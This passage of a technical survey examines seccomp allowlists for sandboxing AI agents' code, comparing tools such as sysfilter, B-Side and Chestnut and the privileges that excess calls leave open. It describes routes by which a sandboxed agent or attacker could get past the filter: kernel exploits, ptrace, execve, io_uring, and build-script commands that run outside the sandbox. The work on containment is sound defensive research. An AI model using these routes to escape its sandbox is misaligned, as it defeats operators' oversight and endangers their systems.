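ctypes.CDLL(None).syscall(41, 2, 1, 0)
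```

The first line calls the `os` module function whose name is stored in `name`. If `name` comes from a file, the script does not show whether the function deletes something or returns the current directory. The second line executes text as Python code, and the third loads a module whose name may also come from outside the script.

Existing tools handle such cases partly through test runs. HODOR runs the program's tests and adds the functions it observes to the call graph. Lei and Shue's analysis traces a variable back to where the program last set it, and uses recorded runs for the names that remain unknown. It resolved every call in the applications they evaluated, including WordPress. If a name stays unresolved, their tool records the failure so that a person can resolve it by hand. An agent's new script usually has no test suite and nobody to resolve the remaining names. Running the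 script to see what it does would also mean running it without the filter, which the operator may want in place beforehand.

Without such runs, static analysis can miss many calls. Wang and colleagues compared static call graphs for seven JavaScript packages with the calls that occurred when the packages ran. HODOR's static analysis found 92% of the links between functions, compared with 80% for JAM, an earlier tool, and 52% for js-callgraph. Some missing links involve ordinary code, such as a program that passes `exec` a function for Node.js to call when the command finishes. In 37 of 168 packages, the analysis detected some system calls only after Wang and colleagues had modelled how built-in functions use the functions passed to them. *Minimalist* reports that its tool for removing unused code from PHP applications can't guarantee a complete call graph either, because the language is so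 dynamic.

The fourth line of Python uses `ctypes`, a module for calling C functions directly, to call the C library's `syscall()` with the number 41, which is `socket` on x86-64. An accurate map would have to list every system call for `ctypes` alone. For an agent's scripts, as for a C program that computes its system call numbers, leaving these calls off the allowlist seems safer than permitting them all.

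Native extensions are compiled libraries that a script loads like any other module. Many popular Python packages, including NumPy, contain them. A map of the interpreter's built-in functions does not cover these extensions, and HODOR does not analyze them. In principle, a tool could summarize each extension as B-Side summarizes shared libraries, and add the extension's functions to the map. This would combine the difficulties of script and binary analysis, because indirect calls inside the extension would bring extra system calls into the allowlist.

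Just-in-time compilation turns parts of a script into machine code while the script runs, so analysis of the interpreter's binary cannot include this code. This probably has little effect on the allowlist, because the new code normally still makes system calls through the interpreter's built-in functions. But it causes problems for a system that tracks the script's progress. Lei and Shue's added instructions work only when PHP's just-in-time compiler is off, as it is by default in PHP 8.4.

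Packages that the agent installs during a task are a more common obstacle. They may add thousands of lines of script code, native extensions and their own dependencies. The sandbox has to analyze all of this before the agent's next command, or use lists that an operator prepared for particular versions. HODOR also supports only CommonJS, the older of the two main Node.js module systems, while newer packages often use ES modules.

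None of these three tools derives allowlists for Python scripts. Lei and Shue expect their method of tracking and enforcement to work for Python and Node.js, which have similar places to add instructions. Someone would still have to build a map of Python's built-in functions and an analysis for Python code.

### Asking the agent for compiled programs

An operator could ask the agent to write in a compiled language, so that the existing tools could analyze the program itself instead of an interpreter. Judging by sysfilter's list for `cat`, the allowlist for a C version of the summing script would probably contain about 50 system calls, compared with 173 for the Python services. It would probably exclude the network calls and `execve`, although that depends on which calls the C library's address-taken functions add.

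Sysfilter and SysPart could not extract any system calls from the Go and Java services that Pancholi and colleagues tested, though B-Side can handle Go's system call wrappers. Java and C# usually need a managed runtime, so choosing them often just replaces one interpreter-like program with another. Rust looks more suitable for static analysis because its programs normally use the C library and, like C programs, can be position-independent. Packaging a Python script as a single executable does not help because the executable still contains the Python interpreter.

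The drawbacks depend on the agent's task. A ten-line calculation in Python becomes a longer program in C, and the agent has to compile it and wait for the analysis after every change. C also allows memory errors, which an attacker could use to take over the program through a malicious input file. Python code rarely has such errors itself, so switching to C would shorten the allowlist but increase the risk that someone exploits the program. Rust avoids most of this risk but usually takes longer to compile.

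Libraries are probably the biggest loss. Agents use Python for data analysis because it already has packages for reading files, drawing charts and fitting models. Without them, the agent must write more code in C or Rust. If the C or Rust version calls the same native libraries that the Python packages use, the analysis has to cover those libraries too, and much of the reduction may disappear.

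## How far derived allowlists exceed what programs need

Counting the unneeded system calls on an allowlist requires knowing which calls the program needs, and no tool can compute that set exactly. Canella and colleagues, who built Chestnut, consider a sound ground truth infeasible because it would require time-consuming formal proofs. Like most other researchers, they instead run the program's tests and use the system calls they record as an estimate of the calls it needs.

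### What a recording leaves out

Recordings tend to miss calls that the program really needs. Rostamipoor and colleagues analyzed Nginx by hand, with caching and directory listings turned on, and found four examples:

- `unlink` deletes old files from the cache, but only once the cache is full. Recording for longer doesn't help unless the tests request enough new files to fill it.
- `lstat` runs when Nginx lists the contents of a directory, which usually happens only when somebody types the address by hand.
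- `getsockopt` and `getsockname` hand open connections over to a new version of Nginx during an upgrade.

An evaluation that relied on such a recording would count all four as false positives. It could make the same mistake with `execve`. Rajagopalan and colleagues never saw this call when they ran Apache, Lighttpd, Nginx and Redis in their default configurations, but each server can use it. Apache and Lighttpd use it to start CGI scripts, which are programs that generate web pages, and Redis uses it to restart itself in debug mode.

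Repeated runs capture more of the system calls a program needs, but can still miss some. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, which describes the tool sysverify, recorded the system calls of 100 programs over 100 runs each, with different inputs. In later tests, some complex programs still made calls missing from the recordings, up to seven for MySQL.

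Canella and colleagues found that the test suites for Memcached and Redis execute 77% of the lines, and the suite for the video converter FFmpeg executes 59.3%. SQLite's developers maintain tests for every branch in their own code, but those tests do not necessarily exercise every error path in the C library.

The direction of the resulting error is predictable. Let $D$ be the set of recorded calls. If the recording contains only calls that the program legitimately needs, then $D \subseteq G$, and therefore

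$$S \setminus G \subseteq S \setminus D \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \setminus S \subseteq G \setminus S$$

Comparing an allowlist with recordings of a program's system calls gives an upper limit on its false positives (calls it allows that the program doesn't need) and a lower limit on its false negatives (calls it blocks that the program does need). The comparison therefore makes the allowlist look looser, and less likely to break the program, than it is.

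How much this matters depends on how long the program will be in use. A web server that runs for years will eventually fill its cache and need `unlink`. If an agent compiles a program, runs it once and deletes it, a call in an error handler that never runs is a privilege the program did not use. A recording of that run would be closer to least privilege than $G$, but the sandbox can't have it before the run.

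### The length of the lists

The largest study, by DeMarinis and colleagues, measured only how long the allowlists are. They ran sysfilter on 33,829 binaries from 8,922 Debian packages and obtained lists for 30,398 of them (89.9%, although the paper reports 91.3%). The median list had 90 of 347 system calls, or 26%. Nine in ten lists had at most 145 calls, and the longest had 215.

In the correctness tests, the allowlists for individual programs had 70 calls for the text processor M4, 107 for the download tool Wget and 128 for Nginx. All the programs passed their test suites under these filters. This is evidence that the lists don't omit calls the programs need, but the tests can't detect unneeded calls on the lists, because a filter that permitted all 347 calls would also pass.

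Rajagopalan and colleagues ran sysfilter independently on six servers, without plugins, and got allowlists of 98 to 119 calls, averaging 106.5. Their own tool, SysPart, averaged 99.5 when it counted only code that runs after `main` begins. TSP, which works from source code, averaged 98.2 for the same phase after they had repaired most of its faults. Access to source code shortened these lists by only about one call on average. All three tools may include many of the same unneeded calls, so their similar results don't show that the lists are close to what the servers need.

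A much more precise call graph may also do little to shorten the allowlist. *PhaseSeed* (2025) runs a program's start-up code in an interpreter with a particular configuration, and uses the pointers it finds there to narrow down which functions can run later. This cut the number of reachable functions from 1,000 to 549 for Memcached, and from 355 to 83 for Monkey, a small web server, but neither program's allowlist became shorter than TSP's. Of the eight programs tested, only Nginx and Lighttpd lost further system calls, four and five respectively.

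Two of Lighttpd's five, `select` and `poll`, dropped out because its default configuration uses `epoll` instead to wait for network events. Whether they were excess depends on whether $G$ describes Lighttpd in general or one installation of it. The same ambiguity affects every figure in this section.

### Lists compared with test runs

Canella and colleagues were the first to estimate how many of the calls on an automatically derived allowlist a program uses. They applied both of Chestnut's components, one for source code and one for binaries, to ten BusyBox utilities and eight larger programs. They then ran each program's test suite, or tried various options if it had none. The table gives averages computed from their results.

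| Programs | Component | Calls allowed | Calls recorded | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten BusyBox utilities | source code | 17.5 | 7.1 | 41% |
| Ten BusyBox utilities | binary | 34.5 | 14.3 | 41% |
| Eight larger programs | source code | 84.3 | 43.0 | 51% |
| Eight larger programs | binary | 94.3 | 44.3 | 47% |
| All 18 | source code | 47.2 | 23.1 | 49% |
| All 18 | binary | 61.1 | 27.6 | 45% |

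The component for source code counts calls only from `main` onward, while the component for binaries also includes start-up code. This probably explains much of the difference in the utilities' lists.

The share of allowed calls that the tests triggered varies widely between programs. With the binary component, the tests triggered 72 of SQLite's 102 allowed calls but only 15 of the 69 allowed for mutool, a program for working with PDF files. SQLite has an unusually thorough test suite, and Canella and colleagues do not name one for mutool, so weaker testing may explain some of mutool's apparent excess.

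The share of allowed calls that appeared in recordings was much lower for Sysverify's static analysis. Its allowlists for 100 programs, 80 of them common utilities, contained an average of 87.3 of 335 system calls, and the recordings contained an average of 14.1, or about 16% of the number allowed. The recordings came from varied inputs rather than the programs' own test suites, which may explain part of the difference from Chestnut's results.

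On average, sysverify listed 39 of the 87 system calls because of a path that includes an indirect call. None of the 100 programs made any of these calls during the tests. This suggests that guessing the targets of indirect calls accounts for much of the excess, but a program may make some of the 39 only in rare conditions.

### What an F1 score means for an allowlist

Thévenon and colleagues compared B-Side, sysfilter and Chestnut on six popular applications. They recorded each application's calls with strace while its full test suite ran, and summarized the comparison in an F1 score. This score combines precision $P$, the share of the list that the program needs, with recall $R$, the share of the needed calls that the list contains:

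$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

False positives lower the precision, and false negatives lower the recall. If a tool misses no calls, then $R = 1$ and the formula can be solved for precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2P}{P+1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

Thévenon and colleagues found that B-Side missed no calls, so its average F1 score of 0.81 corresponds to a precision of 0.81/1.19, or about 68%. Roughly a third of the calls it allowed never occurred in the tests, which would be about 19 calls on a list of 60.

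If a tool does miss calls, its precision is $P = F_1/(2 - F_1/R)$, where $R$ is recall. Lower recall makes the denominator smaller and the precision higher, so $F_1/(2-F_1)$ is a lower bound. Sysfilter's average score of 0.53 gives a precision of at least 36%, and Chestnut's 0.31 gives at least 18%. The bound is close to the actual precision when recall is reasonably high. If sysfilter had found 90% of the recorded calls, its precision would be 38%.

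The following table applies the same conversion to each application.

| Application | B-Side: F1 | B-Side: precision | sysfilter: F1 | sysfilter: precision at least | Chestnut: F1 | Chestnut: precision at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 0.80 | 67% | 0.59 | 42% | 0.33 | 20% |
| Nginx | 0.80 | 67% | 0.62 | 45% | 0.36 | 22% |
| HAProxy | 0.87 | 77% | 0.51 | 34% | 0.32 | 19% |
| Memcached | 0.88 | 79% | 0.58 | 41% | 0.34 | 20% |
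| Lighttpd | 0.81 | 68% | 0.55 | 38% | 0.30 | 18% |
| SQLite | 0.78 | 64% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.24 | 14% |

B-Side's six scores average 0.82, which would put its precision at 70%. The paper reports an average of 0.81, but the difference is too small to matter. A more important uncertainty is whether B-Side really missed no calls. In one passage, Thévenon and colleagues give its list lengths as 49 to 84 calls, and as 58 to 92 "when accounting for false negatives", without explaining which calls those are. If B-Side did miss some, its precision would be a little higher than the table indicates, and its lists would be less safe to use.

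All these figures assume that a program needs only the calls in its recording. If a tool allows a needed call that the test suites did not trigger, that call counts as unnecessary, so the tools' real precision is probably higher. The order of the tools is more reliable than the percentages, because all three were measured against the same recordings.

### Chestnut's conflicting results

Chestnut's low scores contradict the measurements of its developers, Canella and colleagues, who obtained 93 calls for Redis and 106 for Nginx with the binary component. Thévenon and colleagues report that Chestnut listed more than 268 calls for each of these and the other four applications. With lists as short as those Canella and colleagues obtained, Chestnut would have scored about as well as sysfilter.

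Neither paper resolves the conflict. Thévenon and colleagues blame Chestnut's limited search for call numbers and its handling of wrappers. They also found that its lists for most Debian programs had around 270 calls and hardly varied, which suggests that it was adding nearly every system call in the C library regardless of the program. Canella and colleagues used Ubuntu 18.04, whose C library may have suited the tool better. If so, a distribution upgrade could make a useful allowlist almost meaningless without producing an error.

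Sysfilter's results are more consistent. DeMarinis and colleagues obtained 104 calls for Redis, as did Rajagopalan and colleagues, although the DeMarinis figure combines the lists of six Redis programs. Thévenon and colleagues found more than 103 calls for each of their six applications.

### Averages over different programs

Thévenon and colleagues also ran the three tools on 557 Debian binaries, of which 326 are dynamic (they load shared libraries) and 231 are static (all their library code is built in). Some of the paper's percentages don't match its counts. It gives success rates on the dynamic binaries of 85.9% for Chestnut and 30.3% for sysfilter, which would be correct if there were 356 dynamic binaries, not 326. The table below gives recomputed percentages.

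| | B-Side | sysfilter | Chestnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic binaries finished, of 326 | 214 (65.6%) | 108 (33.1%) | 306 (93.9%) |
| Average calls, dynamic | 55 | 96 | 274 |
| Static binaries finished, of 231 | 227 (98.3%) | 1 (0.4%) | 4 (1.7%) |
| Average calls, static | 32 | 24 | 28 |
| Average calls, all finished binaries | 43 | 95 | 271 |

The last row is misleading because B-Side's average of 43 includes 227 static binaries with short allowlists, nearly all of which the other two tools failed to analyze. The averages for dynamic binaries are a fairer comparison, but they still cover different programs because each includes only the binaries that tool finished. Thévenon and colleagues give no averages for the binaries that all three tools completed.

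The 112 dynamic binaries on which B-Side timed out were probably larger or more complicated than the rest and may well need more system calls, so B-Side's average of 55 may be too low for the whole group. However, the unfinished binaries would have to average about 174 calls to raise the overall average to sysfilter's 96. Sysfilter listed fewer than 174 calls for nine in ten of the programs in DeMarinis and colleagues' study, so the timeouts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Sysfilter's average may also be unrepresentative, since it comes from only a third of the binaries.

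The success rates depend heavily on the sample. Sysfilter handled 89.9% of the C and C++ programs in DeMarinis and colleagues' sample but only 33.1% of these dynamic binaries, which Thévenon and colleagues chose because they contain a `syscall` instruction. An agent's ordinary C programs would resemble the first group more closely, and its Go programs would resemble the second.

The averages for static binaries aren't comparable. Sysfilter does not officially support most static binaries, though it accepts some. Canella and colleagues found that on static builds of FFmpeg, BusyBox and Redis, it listed 18, 15 and 12 calls after pruning its call graph, compared with 53, 152 and 74 without pruning. The pruning had removed `main` and most of the rest of the program from the set of reachable functions.

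Redis made 35 different calls in the tests of its static build, so a list of 12 calls must omit at least 23 of them. A tool that omits needed calls looks very precise when average list lengths are compared. The same error may explain the suspiciously short BusyBox list in van der Mark's thesis.

Rossi and colleagues also rank B-Side above sysfilter for accuracy in their 2026 overview. They describe B-Side's accuracy as relatively high and sysfilter's as degraded by dynamic libraries, but they do not add new measurements of either.

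### A ground truth partly resolved by hand

A reference set of needed calls can also come from source code instead of recordings. In *Hybrid Seccomp Profiling with LLM Assistance for Container Security*, the poster that counted indirect calls in C libraries, Ahn, Kim and colleagues built a call graph of musl from its source code and resolved by hand the indirect calls that can lead to a system call. The resulting sets don't depend on what a test happens to trigger. They may still include calls that a program makes only in circumstances that never arise, and the manual work may contain mistakes.

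They also recorded each application with a large number of test programs that a language model had written from the application's documentation and from questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. With both references, it is possible to put limits on how many unneeded calls a list contains. The number of unneeded calls is

$$|S \setminus G| = |S| - |G| + |G \setminus S|$$

The last term is the number of needed calls that the tool missed. The poster reports only the number of missed calls that occurred in the recordings, $|D \setminus S|$. If $D \subseteq G$, the true number is at least this large, so using the reported number gives a minimum for the excess. For Redis, Chestnut's list has at least 87 − 80 + 12 = 19 unneeded calls, and Confine's has at least 206 − 80 + 1 = 127. Replacing $G$ with $D$ throughout gives the maximum, $|S| - |D| + |D \setminus S|$.

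| Application (musl) | Needed | Recorded | Chestnut: allowed | Chestnut: missed | Chestnut: unneeded | Confine: allowed | Confine: missed | Confine: unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 80 | 67 | 87 | 12 | 19–32 | 206 | 1 | 127–140 |
| Nginx | 99 | 71 | 123 | 4 | 28–56 | 256 | 0 | 157–185 |
| Memcached | 81 | 44 | 98 | 3 | 20–57 | 246 | 0 | 165–202 |
| Apache | 56 | 56 | 94 | 3 | 41 | 236 | 0 | 180 |
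| PostgreSQL | 100 | 92 | 113 | 11 | 24–32 | 252 | 1 | 153–161 |

The Memcached row shows roughly how much recordings can distort the result. The tests triggered 44 calls, just over half of the 81 that Memcached needs according to the call graph. Going by the recording, 57 calls on Chestnut's list look unnecessary, but as few as 20 may be. Memcached also had the fewest test programs, at 5,179. PostgreSQL had 114,718, and its recording came within 8 calls of the reference.

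At least a fifth of the calls on every Chestnut list are unneeded, and for Apache the share is 44%, even though Chestnut had access to the source code. These results come from its component for source code, so they don't show how well its binary component performs.

At least 60% of the calls on each of Confine's lists are ones the application itself doesn't need, partly because Confine's lists cover the whole container, while the reference used for comparison covers only the application. Rostamipoor and colleagues tested Confine on 27 container images and found that it blocked just over 145 of 335 calls on average and allowed almost 190.

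The recordings also came from containers, so they may include calls that a start-up script made but the application never needs. If they do, $D$ is not entirely inside $G$ and the limits in the table shift slightly.

Confine produced longer lists for all five images built on musl than for their glibc versions. For Redis, it allowed 206 calls with musl and 148 with glibc. Other programs in the images may be the reason, since many musl-based images use BusyBox for their shell and utilities. An operator who chooses musl because it has fewer indirect calls would need to check that the lists get shorter.

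### Calls that the tools still missed

An allowlist can be longer than necessary and still omit calls that the program needs. Chestnut missed calls in all five applications, even though every list was longer than the reference set. Its list for Redis had seven more calls than the application needs, but left out at least 12 of the needed ones. Comparing only the lengths of the lists would have hidden both errors, because the missing calls partly offset the unnecessary ones.

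The more thorough tests also found more missing calls. Canella and colleagues' own tests of the source-code component had found one missing call each for Redis, Memcached and Apache, and none for Nginx. They also ran a public Nginx server under the derived filter for six months, and it handled about 100,000 requests without a violation. Ahn and colleagues found four calls missing from the Nginx list and three each from the Memcached and Apache lists. The versions may differ, and some of these calls may come from other programs in the containers, but the results are consistent with ordinary testing rarely reaching the missing calls.

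With glibc-based images, Confine allowed between 148 and 249 calls but still missed one or two in each of the five applications. Ahn and colleagues report that the calls the static tools missed caused services to fail or terminate. The short paper that accompanies the poster also reports that Chestnut missed between 6 and 15 calls per application for these images. These figures are less reliable because the paper compares Chestnut's lists for musl builds with recordings from glibc images. The poster marks Chestnut as not applicable to those images.

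### Programs the size of an agent's

Most of these measurements concern large servers. The BusyBox utilities in Canella and colleagues' study are probably a better guide to the small compiled programs that an agent writes. Chestnut's binary component allowed 32 to 39 calls for each of the ten utilities, and the tests triggered 12 to 18. The tests did not trigger about 20 of the allowed calls per utility, compared with 50 for the larger programs.

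Small programs therefore had fewer unneeded calls, but these calls made up a slightly larger share of their lists. Even `true`, which only reports success, was allowed 32 calls and made 12. If the same holds for an agent's ten-line C program, its allowlist would permit about 20 calls that the program never makes. The number could easily be higher with sysfilter, whose list for `cat` has 47 calls, while Chestnut's list for the BusyBox version has 34.

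## What the extra system calls let an agent do

The number of unneeded calls on an allowlist is a poor guide to the harm they allow. Twenty extra calls for reading the clock make a hijacked program hardly more dangerous, but the few needed to open a network connection let it send out every file it can read.

An attacker can use an extra system call for its normal purpose, such as starting a program, connecting to a server or controlling another process, or to trigger a flaw in the kernel code behind it. Kerrisk points out in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* (2023) that each of Linux's roughly 400 system calls is a possible route for attacking the kernel. *SFIP* (2022), a paper on controlling the order in which programs make system calls, treats kernel flaws as the worse case. Exploiting one can give an ordinary user access to root, the administrator account that file permissions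 don't restrict, and an attacker who controls the kernel can also switch off the filter.

### Twenty timer calls and one `execve`

If a small program needs 40 system calls, most of them for start-up, and the analysis adds twenty more for clocks and timers, an attacker who takes over the program can now tell the time, sleep and set alarms. If the analysis instead adds only `execve`, the attacker can run any program in the sandbox that needs no calls beyond those 41. Canella and colleagues note that most versions of the C library contain an instruction sequence that opens a shell using `execve`, so redirecting the program to that sequence may be enough.

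The danger of allowing `execve` depends on the rest of the allowlist, because the new program inherits the filter. Starting `curl`, for example, achieves little if the list lacks `socket`. Hostile code that an agent has already compiled can make all the permitted calls itself, so it gains less from `execve` than an outsider exploiting a memory error does.

`ptrace` can be more dangerous than `execve` because it can give an attacker control of another process that may have no filter. Unless the system's settings prevent this, the attacker can make that process issue the calls that the filter forbids. `mprotect` can make a region of memory executable, which lets an attacker run new machine code instead of piecing together fragments of the existing program. Canella and colleagues report `execve`, its variant `execveat` and `mprotect` separately for this reason. Chestnut's component for binaries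 blocked `execve` and `execveat` in 14 of 18 programs but `mprotect` in none, because programs need it during startup.

A measure of excess privilege could therefore count abilities instead of calls. Give each ability $k$ a weight $v_k$, and list the groups of calls that provide it. Let $e_k(X)$ be 1 if the list $X$ contains at least one complete group, and 0 otherwise. With $S$ as the derived list and $G$ as the calls the program needs, the excess is

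$$P(S) = \sum_k v_k \, e_k(S)\,\bigl(1 - e_k(G)\bigr)$$

The weights below are invented, and a real operator would set them to suit the sandbox.

| Ability | Calls that provide it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Send data to another machine | `socket` with `connect`, or `socket` with `sendto` | 10 |
| Control another process | `ptrace` | 10 |
| Start another program | `execve` or `execveat` | 8 |
| Delete files | `unlink` or `unlinkat` | 4 |
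| Use clocks and timers | any of twenty calls | 1 |

For a program that can already write data but needs none of these abilities, twenty unneeded timer calls together score 1, while one unneeded `execve` scores 8. An unneeded `socket` scores 0 because it can't send anything without another call such as `connect`, and adding `connect` raises the score to 10. Removing `execve` doesn't lower the score if `execveat` stays on the list. If the sandbox has no network connection, the operator can set the first weight to 0.

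An analysis error can also produce a low score. Thévenon and colleagues credit B-Side with leaving `execve` out of its list for Nginx, and Chestnut's component for binaries leaves it out too. But Nginx needs `execve` to upgrade itself, so both lists would break the upgrade. Chestnut also blocked `execve` and `execveat` in all 396 BusyBox utilities. These normally include a shell and `xargs`, which need one of those calls to start other programs, so some of the results are almost certainly false negatives.

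The same formula works for kernel flaws if each flaw counts as an ability that certain calls provide. Timer calls then look less harmless, because Thévenon and colleagues' list of 36 kernel flaws includes one that lets an attacker read memory through `timer_create`, one that leaks information through `adjtimex` and one that can disable the system through `clock_nanosleep`. Only two of the 36 involve `execve`, although one of those lets an attacker gain privileges.

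### Known kernel flaws behind the filters

The sysfilter, B-Side and Chestnut papers each collect known kernel flaws, identify the system calls that trigger them, and check whether the derived filters allow those calls. They do not test an exploit for each flaw under each filter, so the results show only whether a program can still make the necessary calls.

| Tool | Programs | Flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
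| sysfilter | about 30,000 Debian binaries | 23 | between 0.09% and 64.34% of the binaries could still reach each flaw |
| B-Side | Debian binaries | 36 | the filters protected 90.33% of binaries from each flaw, on average |
| Chestnut (binaries) | 18 | 175 | the filters blocked about 62% of the flaws, on average |

The range for sysfilter is wide because the flaws mostly fall into two groups. According to figures from DeMarinis and colleagues, more than half of the binaries could still reach each of 10 of the 23 flaws, while at most about 11% could reach each of another 11. The average over all 23 is 31%. Programs reach the first group through common calls, mostly for networking and starting processes, and the second through specialized calls such as `bpf` and `perf_event_open`.

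The next table lists some of the flaws that sysfilter's and B-Side's developers both examined. For each flaw, it gives the share of binaries that could still reach it and its number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

| Flaw | System calls | sysfilter | B-Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-11508 | `adjtimex` | 0.09% | 0% |
| CVE-2019-13272 | `ptrace` | 0.42% | 16.79% |
| CVE-2016-0728 | `keyctl` | 9.30% | 0% |
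| CVE-2014-5207 | `mount` | 37.54% | 27.58% |
| CVE-2018-14634 | `execve`, `execveat` | 55.18% | 0% |
| CVE-2016-4998 | `setsockopt` | 57.11% | 46.04% |
| CVE-2015-8543 | `socket` | 62.93% | 31.65% |

B-Side's average looks much better than sysfilter's partly because its developers chose different flaws. For the 20 flaws that both studies include, an average of 29% of binaries could still reach each flaw with sysfilter, compared with 14% with B-Side. The studies also tested different programs, and about half of the binaries that B-Side finished analyzing are static ones with short allowlists.

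B-Side's figure of 0% of binaries exposed to CVE-2018-14634 is probably too low, since 38.61% remained exposed to another flaw that requires only `execve`. Thévenon and colleagues probably counted a binary as protected if its allowlist omitted at least one of the calls named for a flaw, even when an attacker could use either one. A binary that was blocked from calling `execveat` but could still call `execve` would then count as protected.

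The number of binaries behind B-Side's average is also unclear. Thévenon and colleagues describe a sample of 557, but all 36 percentages correspond to whole numbers of binaries out of 417. The missing 140 probably include the 116 that B-Side failed to analyze. If all 140 ran without a filter, the average share of protected binaries would drop from 90.33% to about 68%.

Chestnut's average combines results from very different programs. Chestnut's component for binaries blocked 81.8% of the flaws for the ten BusyBox utilities but only 36.38% for the eight larger programs. Canella and colleagues counted a flaw as blocked only if the filter stopped every way of triggering it, including through equivalent calls such as `open` and `openat`. The 175 flaws had 320 variants, and the filters for the larger programs stopped 52% of those variants.

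Their data also show how little the length of a list reveals about its safety:

| Program | Source code: calls allowed | Source code: flaws blocked | Binary: calls allowed | Binary: flaws blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 3 | 172 | 32 | 146 |
| SQLite | 92 | 110 | 102 | 57 |
| git | 82 | 60 | 85 | 102 |
| Nginx | 105 | 56 | 106 | 54 |

For SQLite, the binary component's list allows ten more system calls than the list derived from source code, and it leaves 53 more known flaws reachable. For git, the binary component allows three more calls but blocks 42 more flaws. The two components evidently include different calls, a few of which make many of the known flaws reachable.

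None of the three studies separates flaws that an attacker can reach through calls the program needs from flaws reachable only through calls it doesn't need. The figures for `true` come closest to doing so. Start-up calls, which only the binary component counts, probably account for most of the 26 additional flaws that remain reachable. The program needs some of those calls, but only while it starts.

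### Why flaws behind common calls stay reachable

A program uses `setsockopt` to change a setting of a network socket, which it identifies by number. A web server might use it to reuse a port immediately after a restart. Three of the flaws from 2016 were in the code for settings that load firewall rules. A filter that checks only the system call number has to allow all of these settings or none, so even an exact allowlist leaves the firewall code exposed in any program that needs `setsockopt` for something else.

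Some of the exposure still comes from over-approximation. Sysfilter allows `mount` in at least 37.54% of Debian's programs, although few of them mount file systems. The reason may be that widely used libraries contain the call. B-Side allows at least 60 of the 417 binaries to call `setsockopt` but not `socket`, although a program needs a socket before it can configure one. Unless these programs get their sockets some other way, either `setsockopt` is unnecessary or `socket` is missing from their allowlists.

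A filter can stop an exploit by blocking just one of the system calls it needs. DeMarinis and colleagues report that 19,558 binaries (64.34%) could reach a flaw through `write`, although almost every program can make that call. They report the same number for a flaw reached through `clone` and `unshare`. Either of these calls can create a namespace, a separate view of system resources, in which an ordinary user holds some administrator privileges. For the `write` flaw, DeMarinis and colleagues probably counted only programs that could also create such a namespace.

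High averages can still give a false sense of safety, because an attacker needs only one working flaw. Suppose a kernel has ten unpatched flaws and each is reachable from 9.67% of programs, which is what B-Side's average leaves. If the flaws were independent, the chance that a program could reach at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9033^{10} \approx 64\%$$

In practice the flaws aren't independent, since one call can lead to several of them. For example, all three flaws from 2016 may be reachable unless the filter blocks `setsockopt`.

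### Kernel flaws found with AI

These studies used known flaws, most of which a sandbox operator can remove by updating the kernel. In 2026, AI systems made it much cheaper to find new ones. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November, describes an automated pipeline that found 948 Linux flaws that let a local user gain higher privileges, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reports that the pipeline reproduced 1,724 flaws in all and built working exploits for those 948. The pipeline also drafted patches.

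If derived filters blocked the same share of these 948 flaws as in the older studies, about 92 would remain reachable at B-Side's average blocking rate, and about 603 at Chestnut's average for larger programs. The actual numbers depend on which system calls lead to the new flaws.

GhostLock, a flaw in the kernel code for `futex`, shows how a filter can fail completely. Threads use `futex` to wait for one another, so programs with several threads generally need it, and even an exact list would usually include it. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, reports that Nebula Security found the flaw with an AI system. The exploit gave an ordinary user root access in about five seconds and worked in 97% of attempts on vulnerable systems. It can also break out of containers. A program chooses a `futex` operation by passing a plain number,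 so a filter that checked this argument might block the faulty part if the program used only other operations.

Mascellino (2026) reports another flaw that leads to root access, in the code that schedules network traffic (*AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*). Programs normally configure this code through a socket, so an attacker can probably reach it with common networking calls. A filter for a program that makes no networking calls might well block the attack.

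The agent inside the sandbox may be able to find kernel flaws itself. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview independently developed exploits that gained higher privileges on Linux. An agent that can write, run and revise its own code starts from a much easier position than the outside attacker that sysfilter guards against. Removing unneeded calls is therefore more valuable, because each one left allowed gives the agent more kernel code to test, but flaws behind the needed calls are also more dangerous.

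### What an exact list still permits

A perfect allowlist for a C program that adds up a spreadsheet column would include `openat`, `read` and `write`. If an attacker used a malformed spreadsheet to trigger a memory error and take over the program, those calls would be enough to open a private login key and print it. The agent would then read the key in the program's output and might pass it on.

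Writing files can be just as harmful. In an example from Canella and colleagues, an attacker takes over a privileged program and adds their own login key. Chestnut cannot prevent this if the program needs `open` and `write`. Code in an agent's sandbox might add a command to a build script in the project folder. When the developer later runs that script outside the sandbox, the command runs without the filter.

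Filters that check arguments can narrow some calls, but the most important arguments are often behind pointers:

| System call | What a filter could check | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` | whether the program asks to write | which file |
| `connect` | the socket's number | the address of the other machine |
| `execve` | almost nothing useful | which program, and with which options |
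| `setsockopt` | which setting | the new value, in most cases |
| `mprotect` | whether memory becomes executable | what the memory contains |

A filter could therefore make a program read-only by refusing any `openat` call that requests write access. It would also have to block the newer `openat2`, which passes the access mode through a pointer that the filter can't follow. The program could still read any file that the rest of the sandbox allows it to read.

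Canella and colleagues suggest that a future version of Chestnut could restrict `execve` to paths hardcoded in the program. But a seccomp filter could compare only the path's memory address, so an attacker who changed the text at that address could start a different program.

Programs can also use io_uring, a kernel interface for queuing file and network operations, to perform some of these operations without the filter checking them. Default sandbox profiles therefore often block io_uring altogether.

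### Code that is hostile before the analysis

Canella and colleagues, like DeMarinis and colleagues, assume the program is benign, and Thévenon and colleagues rule out obfuscated binaries. None of the three groups tests what happens when someone deliberately puts hostile code in the program, but the likely outcome follows from how the tools work.

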